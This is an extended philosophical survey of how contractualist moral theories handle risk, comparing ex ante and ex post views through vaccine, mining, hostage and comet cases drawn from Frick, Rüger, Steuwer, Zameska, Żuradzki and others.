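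Frick is especially exposed to this objection because he prefers Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. If we learned which children would die under Vaccine 2, it would look just like Vaccine 3, and he would switch to Vaccine 1 whoever those children were. He can reply that learning the names would create a conflict of interests that did not exist before, and that he owes the children a justification for the choice he actually faced. This reply has some force, since we don't usually blame people for failing to act on facts that nobody had. But Teresa does know the relevant fact, that one of the boys will have an objection.

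The Principle of Full Information also has trouble with Mass Vaccination. Strictly, it does not apply, because Vaccine 2 might work for all million children, and it would then be the better choice. The chance of this is (999/1,000)^1,000,000, or about 3 × 10^−435. If we ignore so small a chance, we again face Reibetanz's problem of when to treat an almost certain harm as certain. A contractualist who ignores it must also ground the planes, since she would ground them if she knew who was going to die, whoever it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can avoid this conclusion because they give extra weight to people who are worse off without assuming that helping the worst off always comes before other gains, however large.

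Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also consider the view, held by some philosophers, that an unequal outcome is less unfair if the loser had an equal chance of winning. If so, they say, Teresa should count the fair chance as part of the outcome. She should ask whether it is better for both boys to have a considerable impairment, or for one to have full sight and the other a severe impairment after an even chance of full sight. The answer depends on how much a fair chance is worth to the boy who loses. Frick could use this to defend Vaccine 2, because each child who dies had an excellent chance of surviving, but he would then be weighing fairness against the deaths and could no longer rely on ex ante Pareto alone.

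The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force faced a real decision of this kind in 2009, when it considered whether to recommend routine mammograms for women in their forties. It judged that for each woman the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits, and recommended against routine screening. This left some women to die early of cancers that screening would have caught. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting as one woman's agent should not advise her to do something she can expect to be bad for her. But they think public officials are also responsible for how health is distributed, and should not treat a slight expected advantage to each woman as enough to justify a policy.

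### Which description of a person counts

The ex ante Pareto principle refers to every person's prospects, but a person's prospects can depend on how we pick that person out. Suppose Teresa had a third medicine, certain to give Adam full sight and leave Bill at 0.65. Bill would do better with the safe medicine, so the third medicine is not better for everyone. But suppose Teresa doesn't know which boy is taller, and we describe the boys by height instead of by name. The taller boy then has an even chance of 1 or 0.65, and so does the shorter one. Each has an expected utility of 0.825, so the third medicine now seems better for everyone. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that the principle gives inconsistent results unless we limit the descriptions we may use.

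In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani considers two ways to complete the definition. Roughly, we could require an option to be better for everyone under at least one set of descriptions, or under all of them. She argues that the looser version is equivalent to a form of utilitarianism. The example shows why, since the third medicine produces the larger total and we needed only a suitable description to make it look better for everyone. She finds the stricter version much more promising, but it raises a problem for Frick. "The child who will die if we choose Vaccine 2" also describes somebody, and that child's prospects under Vaccine 2 are 0. If we allow this description, Vaccine 2 is not better for everyone. If we exclude it, we side with Frick against Reibetanz without having given a reason.

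### Harsanyi's utilitarianism

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1953 that we should judge social arrangements as if we had an equal chance of being anyone in them. Someone who did this would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. Ex ante contractualists also ask which gamble is best, so their view can look the same as Harsanyi's.

The two views agree that Vaccine 2 is better than Vaccine 1, but they disagree about Vaccine 1 and Vaccine 3, where the children's prospects conflict. Vaccine 1 produces a total of 8 million units of utility and Vaccine 3 produces 9.99 million. Harsanyi would choose Vaccine 3, because a person with an equal chance of being any of the children would have an expected utility of 9.99 under Vaccine 3 and 8 under Vaccine 1. An ex ante contractualist would choose Vaccine 1, because a doomed child's prospects under Vaccine 3 are 0, and no other child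 loses more than 2 by receiving Vaccine 1.

As far as anyone can tell, a child who receives Vaccine 2 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. With Vaccine 3, a doomed child has the same odds only if we ask her parents to imagine that she might have been somebody else. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject this device, which is Harsanyi's, because it violates the separateness of persons. James cites John Broome's verdict that Harsanyi's argument rests on "a philosophically unsupported assumption about the nature of morality". When nobody knows which children will die, the ignorance is what Suikkanen calls "natural", and nobody is asked to forget anything, so ex ante contractualists are not imposing a veil of ignorance of their own, as critics sometimes claim they are.

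The contrast with Harsanyi depends on assessing people's prospects when the choice arises, not long before. Suppose that ten million viewers and Jones had to choose a principle before anyone knew which of them would have the accident in the transmitter room. If each viewer loses 1 by missing part of the match and the victim loses 100,000, each person's expected loss would be about 0.01 under a principle of never interrupting the broadcast and nearly 1 under a principle of interrupting it. Leaving the victim on the floor would then be in everyone's interest beforehand, which is the utilitarian result. James can resist this by following Scanlon, who considers how important it is to be able to get help, however unlikely the fortunate are to need it. Frick requires each step to be justifiable to each person when we take it, and by the time Jones is on the floor he has a complaint of 100,000.

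Harsanyi also proved in 1955 that if we accept the ex ante Pareto principle and rank options by the expected value of their outcomes for society, the value of an outcome must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and a person's weight cannot depend on how well off he or she is. That leaves no room for special concern for the worst off. An ex ante contractualist accepts the Pareto principle, so she has to deny that the value of outcomes settles how we should rank options. Frick denies this when he ranks Vaccine 2 above Vaccine 1 and Vaccine 3 below it, although he expects the same number of deaths from Vaccines 2 and 3. The children who would die under Vaccine 3 are therefore protected from that choice only because somebody knows who they are, and Rüger asks what happens if a computer failure destroys the list of names.

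## Victims who can be named and victims who cannot

Philosophers often use a mining accident to compare known and unknown victims. In the version Frick discusses, a miner named Jones is trapped in a shaft and will die unless we pay for a very costly rescue. For the same money, we could make the mine safer for the 100 other people who will ever work there, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. That would save two lives on average, while the rescue would save one.

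Frick thinks we should rescue Jones. His argument, as Rüger reports it, starts with two people. If we had to choose between saving Ann from certain death and cutting Bob's risk of death from 3% to 1%, we should clearly save Ann. Each of the 100 workers has the same claim as Bob, so none of them has a stronger claim than Jones. If we score death at 100, Jones has a complaint of 100 and each worker has a complaint of 2. A utilitarian would add the workers' complaints and get 200, but a contractualist may not add them.

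Frick thinks ex post contractualists have to let Jones die. They expect about two workers to die without the safety work, and each would have a complaint of 100. The strongest complaints on the two sides are then equal, and Scanlon's tie-breaker favours the larger number. Frick objects that this treats some worker as having a stronger claim than Bob's, when none does. He says his opponents can get this result only by adding together what happens to different people in different possible worlds.

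Rüger argues that ex post contractualists don't have to abandon Jones, because they don't know that two workers will die. If the safety work has a 2% chance of saving each worker, it has about a 27% chance of saving exactly two and about a 60% chance of saving two or more. An ex post contractualist can take those odds into account. In *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution* (2020), Rüger defends doing so by comparing the *expected* strongest complaint against each option. There is about an 87% chance that the safety work would save somebody, so the expected strongest complaint against rescuing Jones is about 87. The complaint against leaving him is 100, so this rule also favours the rescue. Miners therefore gives little reason to prefer the ex ante reading.

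Rüger adds that the workers' small risks differ from small harms. Suppose we could either rescue Jones or give all the workers a lifetime's supply of aspirin for the headaches they get from the stuffy air. No one suffers all the headaches combined, but if enough workers each run a small risk of death, somebody will probably die and suffer that harm in full.

### A thousand workers

The ex ante argument for saving Jones doesn't depend on how many other workers there are. With 1,000 of them, the rescue would cause about 20 deaths on average, yet each worker's complaint would still be 2. The same would be true with a million workers and 20,000 expected deaths.

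Frick admits that his view "goes too far" here. He thinks we ought to let Jones die if saving him would lead to enough expected deaths, and that contractualists can allow this only "by scaling back the ambitions of contractualism as a moral theory". On his revised account, the strength of individuals' complaints is one kind of moral reason, and an act's effect on general well-being is another. The second can outweigh the first when saving Jones would lead to a much greater loss of life.

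Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could do the same. In Mass Vaccination, they could say that Vaccine 1 is best as far as complaints go, but that leaving a million children with only one working leg is too great a loss. If both sides can appeal to general well-being whenever their theories give unwelcome results, those results no longer help us choose between the theories. Rüger also suspects that a theory with this much freedom to adjust would explain very little.

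*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) raises a different problem. A lottery is about to select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who is otherwise certain to die. Each New Yorker has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death and therefore a complaint of 0.01, so on the ex ante view we should save Ted. In a more outlandish version, we can save either Ted's left hand or a trillion people whom a lottery will pick from a quintillion inhabitants of Andromeda. Each inhabitant has a one-in-a-million chance of death, which presumably gives them a weaker complaint than Ted's, so the ex ante view again favors Ted. Francis takes this result to refute the ex ante view.

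Frick can appeal to general well-being in both cases. But he cannot simply add up everyone's gains, because enough cured headaches would then outweigh a death. (Francis credits this point to Seth Lazar.) Frick accepts that he needs an account on which 800 deaths outweigh one death but no number of headaches does. According to Francis, this "brings us back to square one", since an account that could do this would already be a satisfactory theory of limited aggregation under risk. We would no longer need the complaints that Frick started with.

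That conclusion is a little too quick. Frick needs individual complaints to explain why we should rescue Jones in the original case with 100 workers, where general well-being favours the safety work. Anyone who shares his judgement about that case has grounds for keeping both kinds of reason. But Frick still needs to explain how many expected deaths it takes to outweigh saving Jones, and why, so Francis is right that the hard part of the problem remains.

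### The lost list of names

In the cases so far, we have known who the victim is. Rüger asks what happens if we know that certain people are doomed but not who they are. Return to Vaccine 3, which is sure to fail 1,000 children who have an unusual genotype. Suppose we have tested all million children and found exactly 1,000 with that genotype, but the computer system broke down before anyone saw their names, and we cannot recover them. Rüger calls the vaccine in this situation V3*.

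As far as anyone can tell, each child has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying under V3*, just as under Vaccine 2. Frick's argument from the single child therefore applies, so he must permit V3* even though he forbids Vaccine 3. In a similar case, where a test could identify the doomed children but would be extremely expensive, he accepts that we may go ahead without testing. Rüger infers that Frick must also accept V3*, where testing is impossible.

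Rüger thinks the loss of the list cannot make this difference. Suppose there are two such vaccines, V3* and V3**, each of which will fail a different thousand children whom nobody can name. We have no reason to prefer either, so we pick V3* at random. Before we use it, a technician restores the list for V3*. Rüger says we clearly should not switch to V3**, since that would favour one thousand children over another for no good reason. On the ex ante view, however, we should switch, because each child on the restored list now has a complaint of 10 against V3*, while nobody has a complaint of more than 0.01 against V3**. If the technician then restored the other list too, the reason for switching would disappear.

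A defender of Frick could say that justification always depends on what we know, and that we knew more after the technician's repair. This is a fair point about blame, because it would be harsh to condemn someone for failing to protect children whom nobody could identify. But the question here is what to choose, and before the repair we already knew that exactly 1,000 particular children would die under V3*.

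### The person in the last box

Rüger makes the same point with a case where the ex ante view has an even less welcome result. A villain has put 26 hostages, from Ann to Zeta, in separate glass boxes. Zeta's box has ordinary glass, and the other 25 have extra-heavy glass. You must tell the villain either to fire at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or to fire at the other 25. The heavy glass would deflect those bullets, but the debris would permanently disfigure each of the 25, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone.

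Zeta has a complaint of 10 against your choosing her box, and each of the others has a complaint of 0.5 against your choosing theirs. Both kinds of contractualist agree that you should save Zeta.

Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the box with ordinary glass. Each hostage has a 1/26 chance of being that person. If the villain fires at the 25 heavy boxes, each hostage has an expected utility of 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. If he fires at the ordinary box, each has an expected utility of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. Since this is higher for every hostage, the ex ante Pareto principle implies that you should let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

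The number of heavy boxes determines this result. A death counts as a loss of 10 and each disfigurement as a loss of 0.5, so twenty disfigurements equal one death. With fewer than twenty heavy boxes, each hostage's odds favour sparing the person behind the ordinary glass. With more than twenty, they favour sacrificing that person. A utilitarian who added up the harms would draw the line at the same number. Rüger concludes that Frick has allowed the aggregation that contractualists wanted to exclude. Frick describes his method as counting the numbers "without aggregating", because each hostage considers only his or her own odds, and the size of the group matters only because it affects those odds. That describes the reasoning accurately, but one person still dies to spare others from disfigurement.

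Frick cannot appeal to general well-being this time, because killing the one also minimises the total loss (10 units against 12.5). His argument about Jones does not help either, because it gives Jones priority for having the strongest claim, and behind opaque glass all 26 hostages have equally strong claims. Rüger points out that Frick would need to show that being identified matters in itself, which the argument about Jones doesn't do.

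Jeff McMahan and Tom Sinclair suggested to Rüger a reply that Frick could make. They argued that there is a fact about who is in the last box, so it isn't really true that each hostage has a 1/26 chance of being there, and killing that person is not in everyone's interest. Rüger answers that Frick cannot say this, because there is also a fact about which children V3* will fail, and Frick ignores it. A contractualist who took such facts into account would have to treat V3* exactly like Vaccine 3.

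### Dust, Wheel and Guns

Steuwer accepts that consequence, which he reaches through a series of cases from Otsuka's *Risking life and limb* (2015). In these cases, a comet is carrying a pathogen that will kill millions of people unless the government acts. One way of stopping it would release a hazard over Florida, and a resident called Bob Johnson would lose his leg. The alternative puts the forty million people of California at risk, and the cases differ in how the victim is determined.

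- In *Dust*, a cloud over California will kill exactly one person, who has a genetic predisposition that nobody can trace in time.
- In *Wheel*, a gigantic roulette wheel in the sky will spin at random and drop a ball that kills exactly one Californian.
- In *Guns*, a separate gun points at each Californian, and each gun has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing.

In all three cases, each named Californian runs the same risk and the expected number of deaths is one. In Guns, however, a death is not certain. There is a 63% chance of at least one, a 26% chance of at least two and an 8% chance of at least three.

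Suppose Bob loses 20 by losing his leg and a Californian loses 100 by dying. On Frick's view each Californian has a complaint of 100 × 1/40,000,000, or 0.0000025, so the hazard should go to California in every case. Many people find this hard to accept in Dust. Otsuka argues that the Californians' risks differ from the football viewers' disappointments because the risks add up to the death of one actual person. We could name that person, as we can name Bob, if we knew who it was. Steuwer reports that Otsuka would also protect the Californians in Wheel.

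Guns is harder for an ex post contractualist. Reibetanz's restriction to certain harm would separate Guns from Wheel, but a tiny chance of the roulette ball missing would erase the difference, like the chance that her mine was a dud. Steuwer thinks the best repair is to construct "statistical persons" by ranking the people in each outcome from worst off to best off. The worst-off Californian, whoever that turns out to be, has a 63% chance of dying and a complaint of 63, which still outweighs Bob's 20. The next has a complaint of 26, the next 8, and so on, and the complaints of all forty million add up to 100.

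Whether we should add them is a further question. The philosopher Victor Tadros thinks we have a special reason to avoid an act that is sure to kill someone. He would prefer a risk with a 75% chance that somebody dies, including a 25% chance that two people do, to the certainty of one death, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Steuwer objects that this gives less weight to the second person's death merely because somebody else has died too. He thinks ex post contractualists should want to treat cases alike when the expected losses are equal, a principle he calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. According to Francis, Otsuka also holds that the expected number of victims is what matters in such cases. By that measure Guns is no different from Wheel. (Steuwer goes on to argue, with a case in which all the Californians die together or none do, that no ex post view can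 keep both this principle and the discounting.)

### When the victim's fate is already fixed

Steuwer's own view is ex ante, but he uses objective probability where Frick uses epistemic probability. In Dust, the phrase "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" refers to the same person whatever happens next. That person has a 100% chance of dying if the cloud goes to California, and therefore has a full complaint against sending it there. In Wheel, by contrast, "the Californian whom the ball will hit" could turn out to be anyone. Before the wheel spins, nobody has more than a one-in-forty-million chance of death, and so nobody has a complaint that comes close to Bob's. The same is true in Guns. The views then send the hazard to different places:

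| | Chance that at least one Californian would die | Frick | Steuwer | Otsuka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 100% | California | Florida | Florida |
| Wheel | 100% | California | California | Florida |
| Guns | 63% | California | California | Florida |

Steuwer's view also gives the answers Rüger wanted in his own cases. The person behind the ordinary glass is already there and has a full complaint of 10 against the villain's bullet. The children whom V3* will fail already have the genotype, and the loss of the list doesn't weaken their complaints.

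To defend the line between Dust and Wheel, Steuwer imagines the president apologising to the victim. The president might address Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara by name, or "the Californian with the genetic predisposition". Either way the president is speaking to one person, and the name adds nothing of moral importance. Contractualists ask what could be justified to people under idealised conditions, so Steuwer thinks those conditions should also remove our ignorance of names. But in Wheel, an advance apology to whomever the ball will hit has no particular recipient. Bob could fairly ask for whose sake he must lose his leg, and no one could ever answer him, because the wheel never spins if we spare the Californians.

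An ex post contractualist can reply that if the wheel does spin, the dead person will be as real as Bob. This disagreement is hard to settle because it concerns whether we owe a justification to the people who now exist, each with their present prospects, or to whoever ends up bearing the loss. But Steuwer also argues that a Californian who could escape a one-in-forty-million risk only by letting Bob lose a leg would have to accept the risk, just as we must call an ambulance for an injured stranger even though the ambulance might run us over. Since she could not permissibly let Bob lose his leg to spare herself that risk, she can hardly complain if someone else, who has no reason to favour her, declines to do it for her.

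The view also partly answers Mahtani's problem about which descriptions of a person count. In an example Steuwer adapts from her, two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, have different diseases, and a doctor must give both the same treatment without knowing who has which disease. Described by name, each patient has a fifty-fifty chance of having either disease, so their interests seem to coincide. Described as "the patient with disease x" and "the patient with disease y", they have opposed interests. Steuwer thinks the doctor should use the descriptions by disease, because she knows that whatever she does will benefit one patient at the other's expense. He allows any description that picks out the same person in every outcome still open to us, which admits "the child with the genotype" but excludes "the child whom the vaccine will happen to fail". This rule is more principled than preferring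 names, but it works only if fixed facts really differ from open chances.

### Luck, doom and determinism

Steuwer argues that this difference matters morally by extending John Broome's point about lotteries. Someone who loses a fair lottery could have won, so she has a weaker complaint than someone who never had a chance. Steuwer applies the idea to a story, possibly untrue, that Anatol Rapoport told about an Allied air base in the Second World War. Only a quarter of the pilots were expected to survive their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them would have flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would have been excused from flying. This would have doubled the survival rate, but it would have doomed particular men, and the base rejected it.

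In Steuwer's variation, all the pilots take off, and nobody knows which planes are on one-way missions. As far as each pilot knows, he has a 50% chance of dying, compared with 75% under the usual arrangement, so Frick's view may favour the plan. Steuwer thinks the plan is no less objectionable than before, because half the men are still flying to certain death. Not everyone will agree, since a pilot who cared mainly about getting home would have good reason to prefer the plan.

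A more general objection is that there may be no objective chances of the relevant kind. If the state of the world an hour ago already settled where the roulette ball would land, then the victim in Wheel was as doomed as the victim in Dust. Every bystander whom a plane will kill would also be doomed, and Steuwer's view would forbid flying. He replies that whether something is a matter of chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. A complete account of the particles might settle how a coin will land, but a complete account of people, coins and other ordinary objects would not. People can choose to toss a coin but cannot choose to toss it with a force of exactly 0.18346 newtons, so the chances that matter for their choices are those at the level of people and coins. At that level, road accidents and falling debris are matters of chance, and we may impose the risk.

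It isn't clear that this reply supports Steuwer's classification of Dust. A genetic predisposition is also a fact about molecules, and it need not show in the victim's ordinary life. Steuwer could say that a gene is a stable trait that a laboratory could detect, while nobody could measure every influence on how a coin lands. But then the distinction between doom and luck depends partly on what people can find out, which is close to the position of Frick's that he rejects.

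The distinction also has an awkward implication for vaccines. Suppose a vaccine against a serious but non-fatal disease kills one child in a million. If the deaths come from random mutations, Steuwer counts each child's complaint as tiny. If they come from a rare gene, some children are certain to die if vaccinated, so they have full complaints against dying. We would then have to withhold the vaccine, unless the disease was bad enough for the other children's complaints to add up against a death under limited aggregation. Steuwer accepts that the mechanism matters, though parents may find this surprising when the odds are the same either way.

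Steuwer does not fully escape the problem of Ted either, since the lottery that threatens the 800 New Yorkers is random. He imagines a wheel that drops ten balls and kills ten of the forty million Californians, each of whom has a one-in-four-million chance of being hit. Many people would let Bob lose his leg rather than let ten people die. Many of the same people would vaccinate all forty million Californians against a disease that causes a two-month limp, even if the vaccine had the same chance of killing each of them. They would also save Bob's leg rather than prevent any number of temporary limps. These three preferences form a cycle. Steuwer avoids it by giving up the first, and adds that some very large number of expected deaths may override a complaint like Bob's, as a catastrophe may override a right.

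Francis replies that limited aggregation produces circular preferences even when there is no risk, so the circle is not a special reason to give up the judgement about ten deaths. Steuwer also says that describing the choice as one between ten deaths and a leg begs the question, because the ex ante contractualist sees a choice between a leg and many tiny risks. Francis answers that both descriptions are true. Eight million New Yorkers face a small risk if we save Ted, and 800 of them will die. An ex ante contractualist needs a reason to set the second fact aside, and Steuwer's appeal to what each person could have demanded is probably the best available.

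### People who may not exist

Ex post contractualists usually give no priority to known victims. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that these contractualists should give priority to people who are known to exist. Suppose you must either point a revolver at someone and pull the trigger once, knowing that one of its six chambers holds a bullet, or press a button that destroys an opaque box, knowing there is a one-in-six chance that somebody is inside.

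Each option has a one-in-six chance of killing one person, so under Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss it shouldn't matter which you choose. Zameska thinks you must destroy the box. If someone is in it, that person and the person facing the gun have equally strong objections, and you could justify either choice. If the box is empty, nobody objects to your destroying it, and firing the gun would endanger the other person without protecting anyone. So you can justify destroying the box in either case, but you can justify firing only if the box is occupied.

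The argument depends on Scanlon's idea that we judge principles from *standpoints*, the general positions that people might occupy. Zameska holds that standpoints matter only because they represent real people to whom we owe a justification. A standpoint is *definite* if we are sure that somebody occupies it and *indefinite* if we aren't. Knowing a victim's name matters only as evidence that there is a victim. The argument therefore supports the common preference for identified people only where the unidentified victims might not exist. In Wheel, for example, somebody is sure to be hit, so the argument gives Bob no priority.

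Zameska also distinguishes this from Steuwer's contrast between chance and ignorance. By the time you choose, the revolver's cylinder has stopped spinning and the box is either occupied or empty, so in both cases we are merely ignorant of a settled fact. But with the gun, we don't know what will happen to a person, while with the box, we don't know whether there is a person at all.

But Zameska treats these two kinds of ignorance very differently, considering what would be justifiable if the box were empty but not what would be justifiable if the chamber were empty. If the box is occupied and the chamber is empty, destroying the box kills someone to spare another person a harmless click. The chance of this is 1/6 × 5/6, or 5/36, which is also the chance that the box is empty and the chamber loaded. So if we take both facts into account, the two choices are equally likely to be unjustifiable.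 Zameska can reply that an ex post contractualist gives the person facing the gun a full complaint against death whatever the odds. But that is the most contested feature of the ex post view, and Zameska does not give the person who may be in the box the same full complaint.

Zameska considers a version of the case in which there is a one-in-six chance that the box holds a hundred people. Priority for definite standpoints still seems to require destroying the box to spare one person a one-in-six risk of death. Zameska replies that contractualists face implausible results about numbers even without risk, and grants that some readers may take the case as an objection to contractualism itself. This version also weakens the original argument, which treated destroying the box as the safe choice. If Scanlon's tie-breaker is sound, destroying a box with a hundred people in it is not justifiable.

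### Whether being identified matters at all

The economist Thomas Schelling described the preference for known victims in 1968. If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation to prolong her life until Christmas, he wrote, people will flood the post office with small change. If hospitals in Massachusetts will deteriorate without a sales tax and a few more people will die, hardly anyone will reach for a chequebook. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki 2018) reviews the evidence for this effect and the main attempts to justify it. In one study by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people gave more when the researchers had already picked the recipient than when the researchers would pick one later, even though the donors knew they would never learn anything about the person.

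Żuradzki separates three kinds of case that psychologists usually treat as one: we can name the victim only afterwards, we can never name the victim because our instruments aren't good enough, or there is no fact about who the victim would have been. He reserves "statistical" for the last kind. An example is the person whom a vaccination programme saved, if nothing in the world settles who would otherwise have died.

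Caspar Hare thinks only this kind of case makes a moral difference. In an example that Żuradzki bases on his work, Alice and one of her four friends will die if you do nothing. You can save Alice, or you can protect all four friends and so save the one who would have died. If chance would have picked that friend, there is no truth about which of them you saved. You only raised each friend's chance of survival from 75% to 100%. Hare holds that, other things being equal, we should do something very good for one person rather than something fairly good for each of four, so you should save Alice. However, he gives this consideration only enough weight to break ties, and thinks we should save two merely statistical people rather than one identified person. Frick thinks it can outweigh several expected deaths.

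Norman Daniels gave a different reason for helping Alice, arguing that risk is worse when it is concentrated on one person. Alice is certain to die without help, while each friend has only a 25% chance of dying. Żuradzki replies that a concern for spreading chances fairly can instead favour the unidentified. Suppose all five people will die unless you act, and you can either save Anthony for certain or save one of the other four at random. Giving four people a 25% chance each spreads the chances more widely than saving Anthony for certain. Steuwer accepts a similar result in a rescue adapted from Hare, where you can go north and save one person or go south and save one of two people, with a coin toss deciding which. The southerners' two complaints about losing a 50% chance of life, together with a complaint about unfairness, may outweigh the northerner's complaint.

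Żuradzki concludes that identification has no moral importance, at least for public officials. Knowing someone's surname, identity number, genotype or face, he argues, tells us nothing that could give that person a stronger claim to help than anyone else. Such knowledge matters between friends, but a health ministry is not a friend of the people it serves. The question affects how to spend money on AIDS in Africa, where prevention may save more people than the same amount spent on treating those already ill. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that the lives saved by prevention are just as real. Frick has defended giving some priority to the sick.

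This argument works well against the idea that a name gives someone a special claim, but Frick need not hold that idea. He can say that Jones has priority because Jones will certainly die without help, and that the name is merely how we know this. The cost of testing raises a more serious objection. Suppose a vaccine will fail the carriers of a rare gene, and nobody has yet been tested for it. According to Żuradzki, Frick would require us to protect the carriers by choosing Vaccine 1 if a test were simple and free, but would let us use the risky vaccine if testing were extremely costly. The invention of a cheaper test could therefore change what we owe the carriers, even though neither they nor their prospects of survival had changed.

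Duties normally depend partly on what we can find out. A doctor who skips a cheap allergy test wrongs a patient in a way that a doctor who has no test available does not. But Frick's view gives an official who prefers the risky vaccine a motive to keep testing expensive, and Frick discusses only the two extremes of cost. For any test priced in between, we would have to decide, before knowing who the carriers are, how much they could ask us to spend on identifying them.

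## Procedures that are good for everyone until someone is picked

In the vaccine case, a rare gene determines who will be harmed before anyone chooses a vaccine. In Scanlon's example of people conscripted into medical experiments, the policy itself determines who is harmed, and the selection happens after everyone has had good reason to welcome the policy. Suikkanen calls this the Problem of Ex Ante Rules.

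The figures in this example are added for illustration and use the scale from Mass Vaccination (10 for full health, 8 for life with one paralysed leg, 0 for death). In a country of a million, a disease will paralyse one leg in one in ten people, and nobody can predict who will be affected. Doctors could find a perfect cure by experimenting on 100 people, all of whom would die. Nobody volunteers, so the government proposes to pick 100 people by lot and force them to take part.

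Without the experiments, each person has an expected utility of 9/10 × 10 + 1/10 × 8 = 9.8. With them, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked and will otherwise stay healthy, so expected utility rises by 0.199 to 0.9999 × 10 = 9.999. Each person has a complaint of 0.001 against the lottery and 0.2 against doing without it, so an ex ante contractualist seems committed to approving the lottery. An official could even tell the 100 people picked that the scheme had been in their best interest.

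An ex post contractualist rejects the scheme because someone who dies in the laboratory has a complaint of 10, while someone who loses the use of a leg has a complaint of only 2. But this depends on the disease not being fatal. If it killed one person in a hundred, 10,000 people would die without the experiments and 100 with them. The strongest complaints would then be equal, and Scanlon's tie-breaker would favour the experiments. To reject this version, ex post contractualists need another objection to forcing people into a laboratory. According to Suikkanen, Scanlon's list of reasons for rejecting principles includes not having control over one's own body.

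### Frick's decomposition test

Frick answers that an ex ante contractualist should assess such a procedure one act at a time. James Lenman and Rahul Kumar have given similar answers. The *decomposition test* works like this:

1. List the voluntary acts that the procedure requires, in order.
2. For each act, work out every person's prospects if it goes ahead and if it doesn't, using what people know at that moment.
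3. Compare the strongest complaint on each side.
4. If any act on the list fails, reject the whole procedure, however good it looked at the start.

The experiments require three acts.

| Act | Strongest complaint against going ahead | Strongest complaint against stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting the rule | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Drawing the 100 names | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Experimenting on the people picked | 10 | 0.2 |

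Suppose the lottery picks Dora. Before the draw, she had to discount her complaint against dying to 1/10,000 of its full strength, but now it has its full strength of 10. Nobody else's complaint has grown to match it, so the doctors may not begin, and the government should not have adopted a rule requiring them to.

Mass vaccination passes. At each injection, the child's complaint is only 0.01, compared with 2 for the vaccine that paralyses, because nobody knows which children will be unlucky. The virus kills those children after the last injection, when there is no further act that anyone must justify to them. Air travel passes for a similar reason, since no pilot takes off knowing that debris will hit Jeb. If a pilot knew that a loose panel was about to fall on Jeb's field and could prevent this by arriving ten minutes late, flying straight on would fail.

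Frick's argument from the single child divides Mass Vaccination by person instead of by act. Endörfer points out that this is impossible when one group runs the risk and another gets the benefit, because the gamble is bad for the people at risk. Since Jeb's risk is tiny at every take-off, flying can therefore pass the decomposition test even if it is not in his interest.

### What the test costs

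The test conflicts with Frick's main argument for the risky vaccine, that we can justify to each child whatever is best for each child, given what we know. The experiments are also best for each person when the government adopts the rule. If Frick rejects them, he has to say that a procedure can be better for everybody and still be wrong, and that the ex ante Pareto principle holds only for single acts or for procedures whose later steps pass the test.

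Kerah Gordon-Solmon discusses this move in *Should Contractualists Decompose?* (2019). According to a notice from Queen's University, she draws out the core thoughts behind contractualism to solve a problem it has with conflicts that involve substantial risks and benefits. The most central of those thoughts, that we must be able to justify ourselves to each person, can be used for or against the test. It supports the test because Dora is asking the doctors to justify what they are doing to her now. If they could reply that she would have liked the odds last week, the broadcaster could say the same to Jones on the floor of the transmitter room. But each of the 100,000 people who will lose the use of a leg can also object that the government turned down a policy that was good for everyone, including Dora.

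The test also rules out a result that many ex ante contractualists want. Suppose we can save either one person from death, a loss of 10, or a hundred people from paralysis in one leg, a loss of 2 each. Suikkanen notes that ex ante contractualists can favour the hundred, because under a general rule any given person is far more likely to be one of the many. If each of the 101 people is equally likely to be in any position, a rule of saving the one gives everyone an expected loss of 100/101 × 2, or about 1.98. A rule of saving the hundred reduces this to 1/101 × 10, or about 0.1. But when the rescuer arrives, the one has a complaint of 10 and nobody else has a complaint above 2, so the test requires us to save the one. A contractualist who uses the test to protect Dora can't also appeal to everyone's earlier prospects to justify saving the hundred.

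### When the news arrives

Most people are glad that the test blocks the experiments, because they are so repugnant. But it can also block policies that seem quite decent. Suppose the risky vaccine comes in two doses, a week apart, and a blood test after the first dose can show which children will not respond and so will die if we carry on. We could still switch to the vaccine that saves everyone but paralyses a leg. The factory can make only one kind, so we would have to switch all million children.

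If the laboratory reports after the second dose, every step is permitted, so we go ahead. Every child starts with an expected utility of 9.99, and about 1,000 die. If it reports before the second dose, about 1,000 known children each have a complaint of 10 against continuing, while the others each have a complaint of 2 against switching. We must therefore switch, and all million children end up at 8. The earlier report lowers every child's prospects by 1.99, so any parent asked before the first dose would prefer the later one.

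Frick can reply that the early report gives officials a chance to save particular children they know are dying, and that ignoring those children would be callous. That is a good reason to switch once the report arrives. But the officials can predict before they start that they will have to abandon the risky vaccine, whichever children fail to respond. So there is no point in giving the first dose, even though the whole course would be better for every child than the alternative.

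Someone who combined pairwise comparison with the Principle of Full Information, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve defend, would choose the safe vaccine at the outset, whatever the laboratory's timetable. She would also choose it if no blood test existed, which is the ex post result that Frick wanted to avoid. In *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017), Joe Horton argues that we should give up the rule of minimising the strongest individual complaint, because it has implausible implications in cases of risk whether we apply it to people's prospects or to their outcomes.

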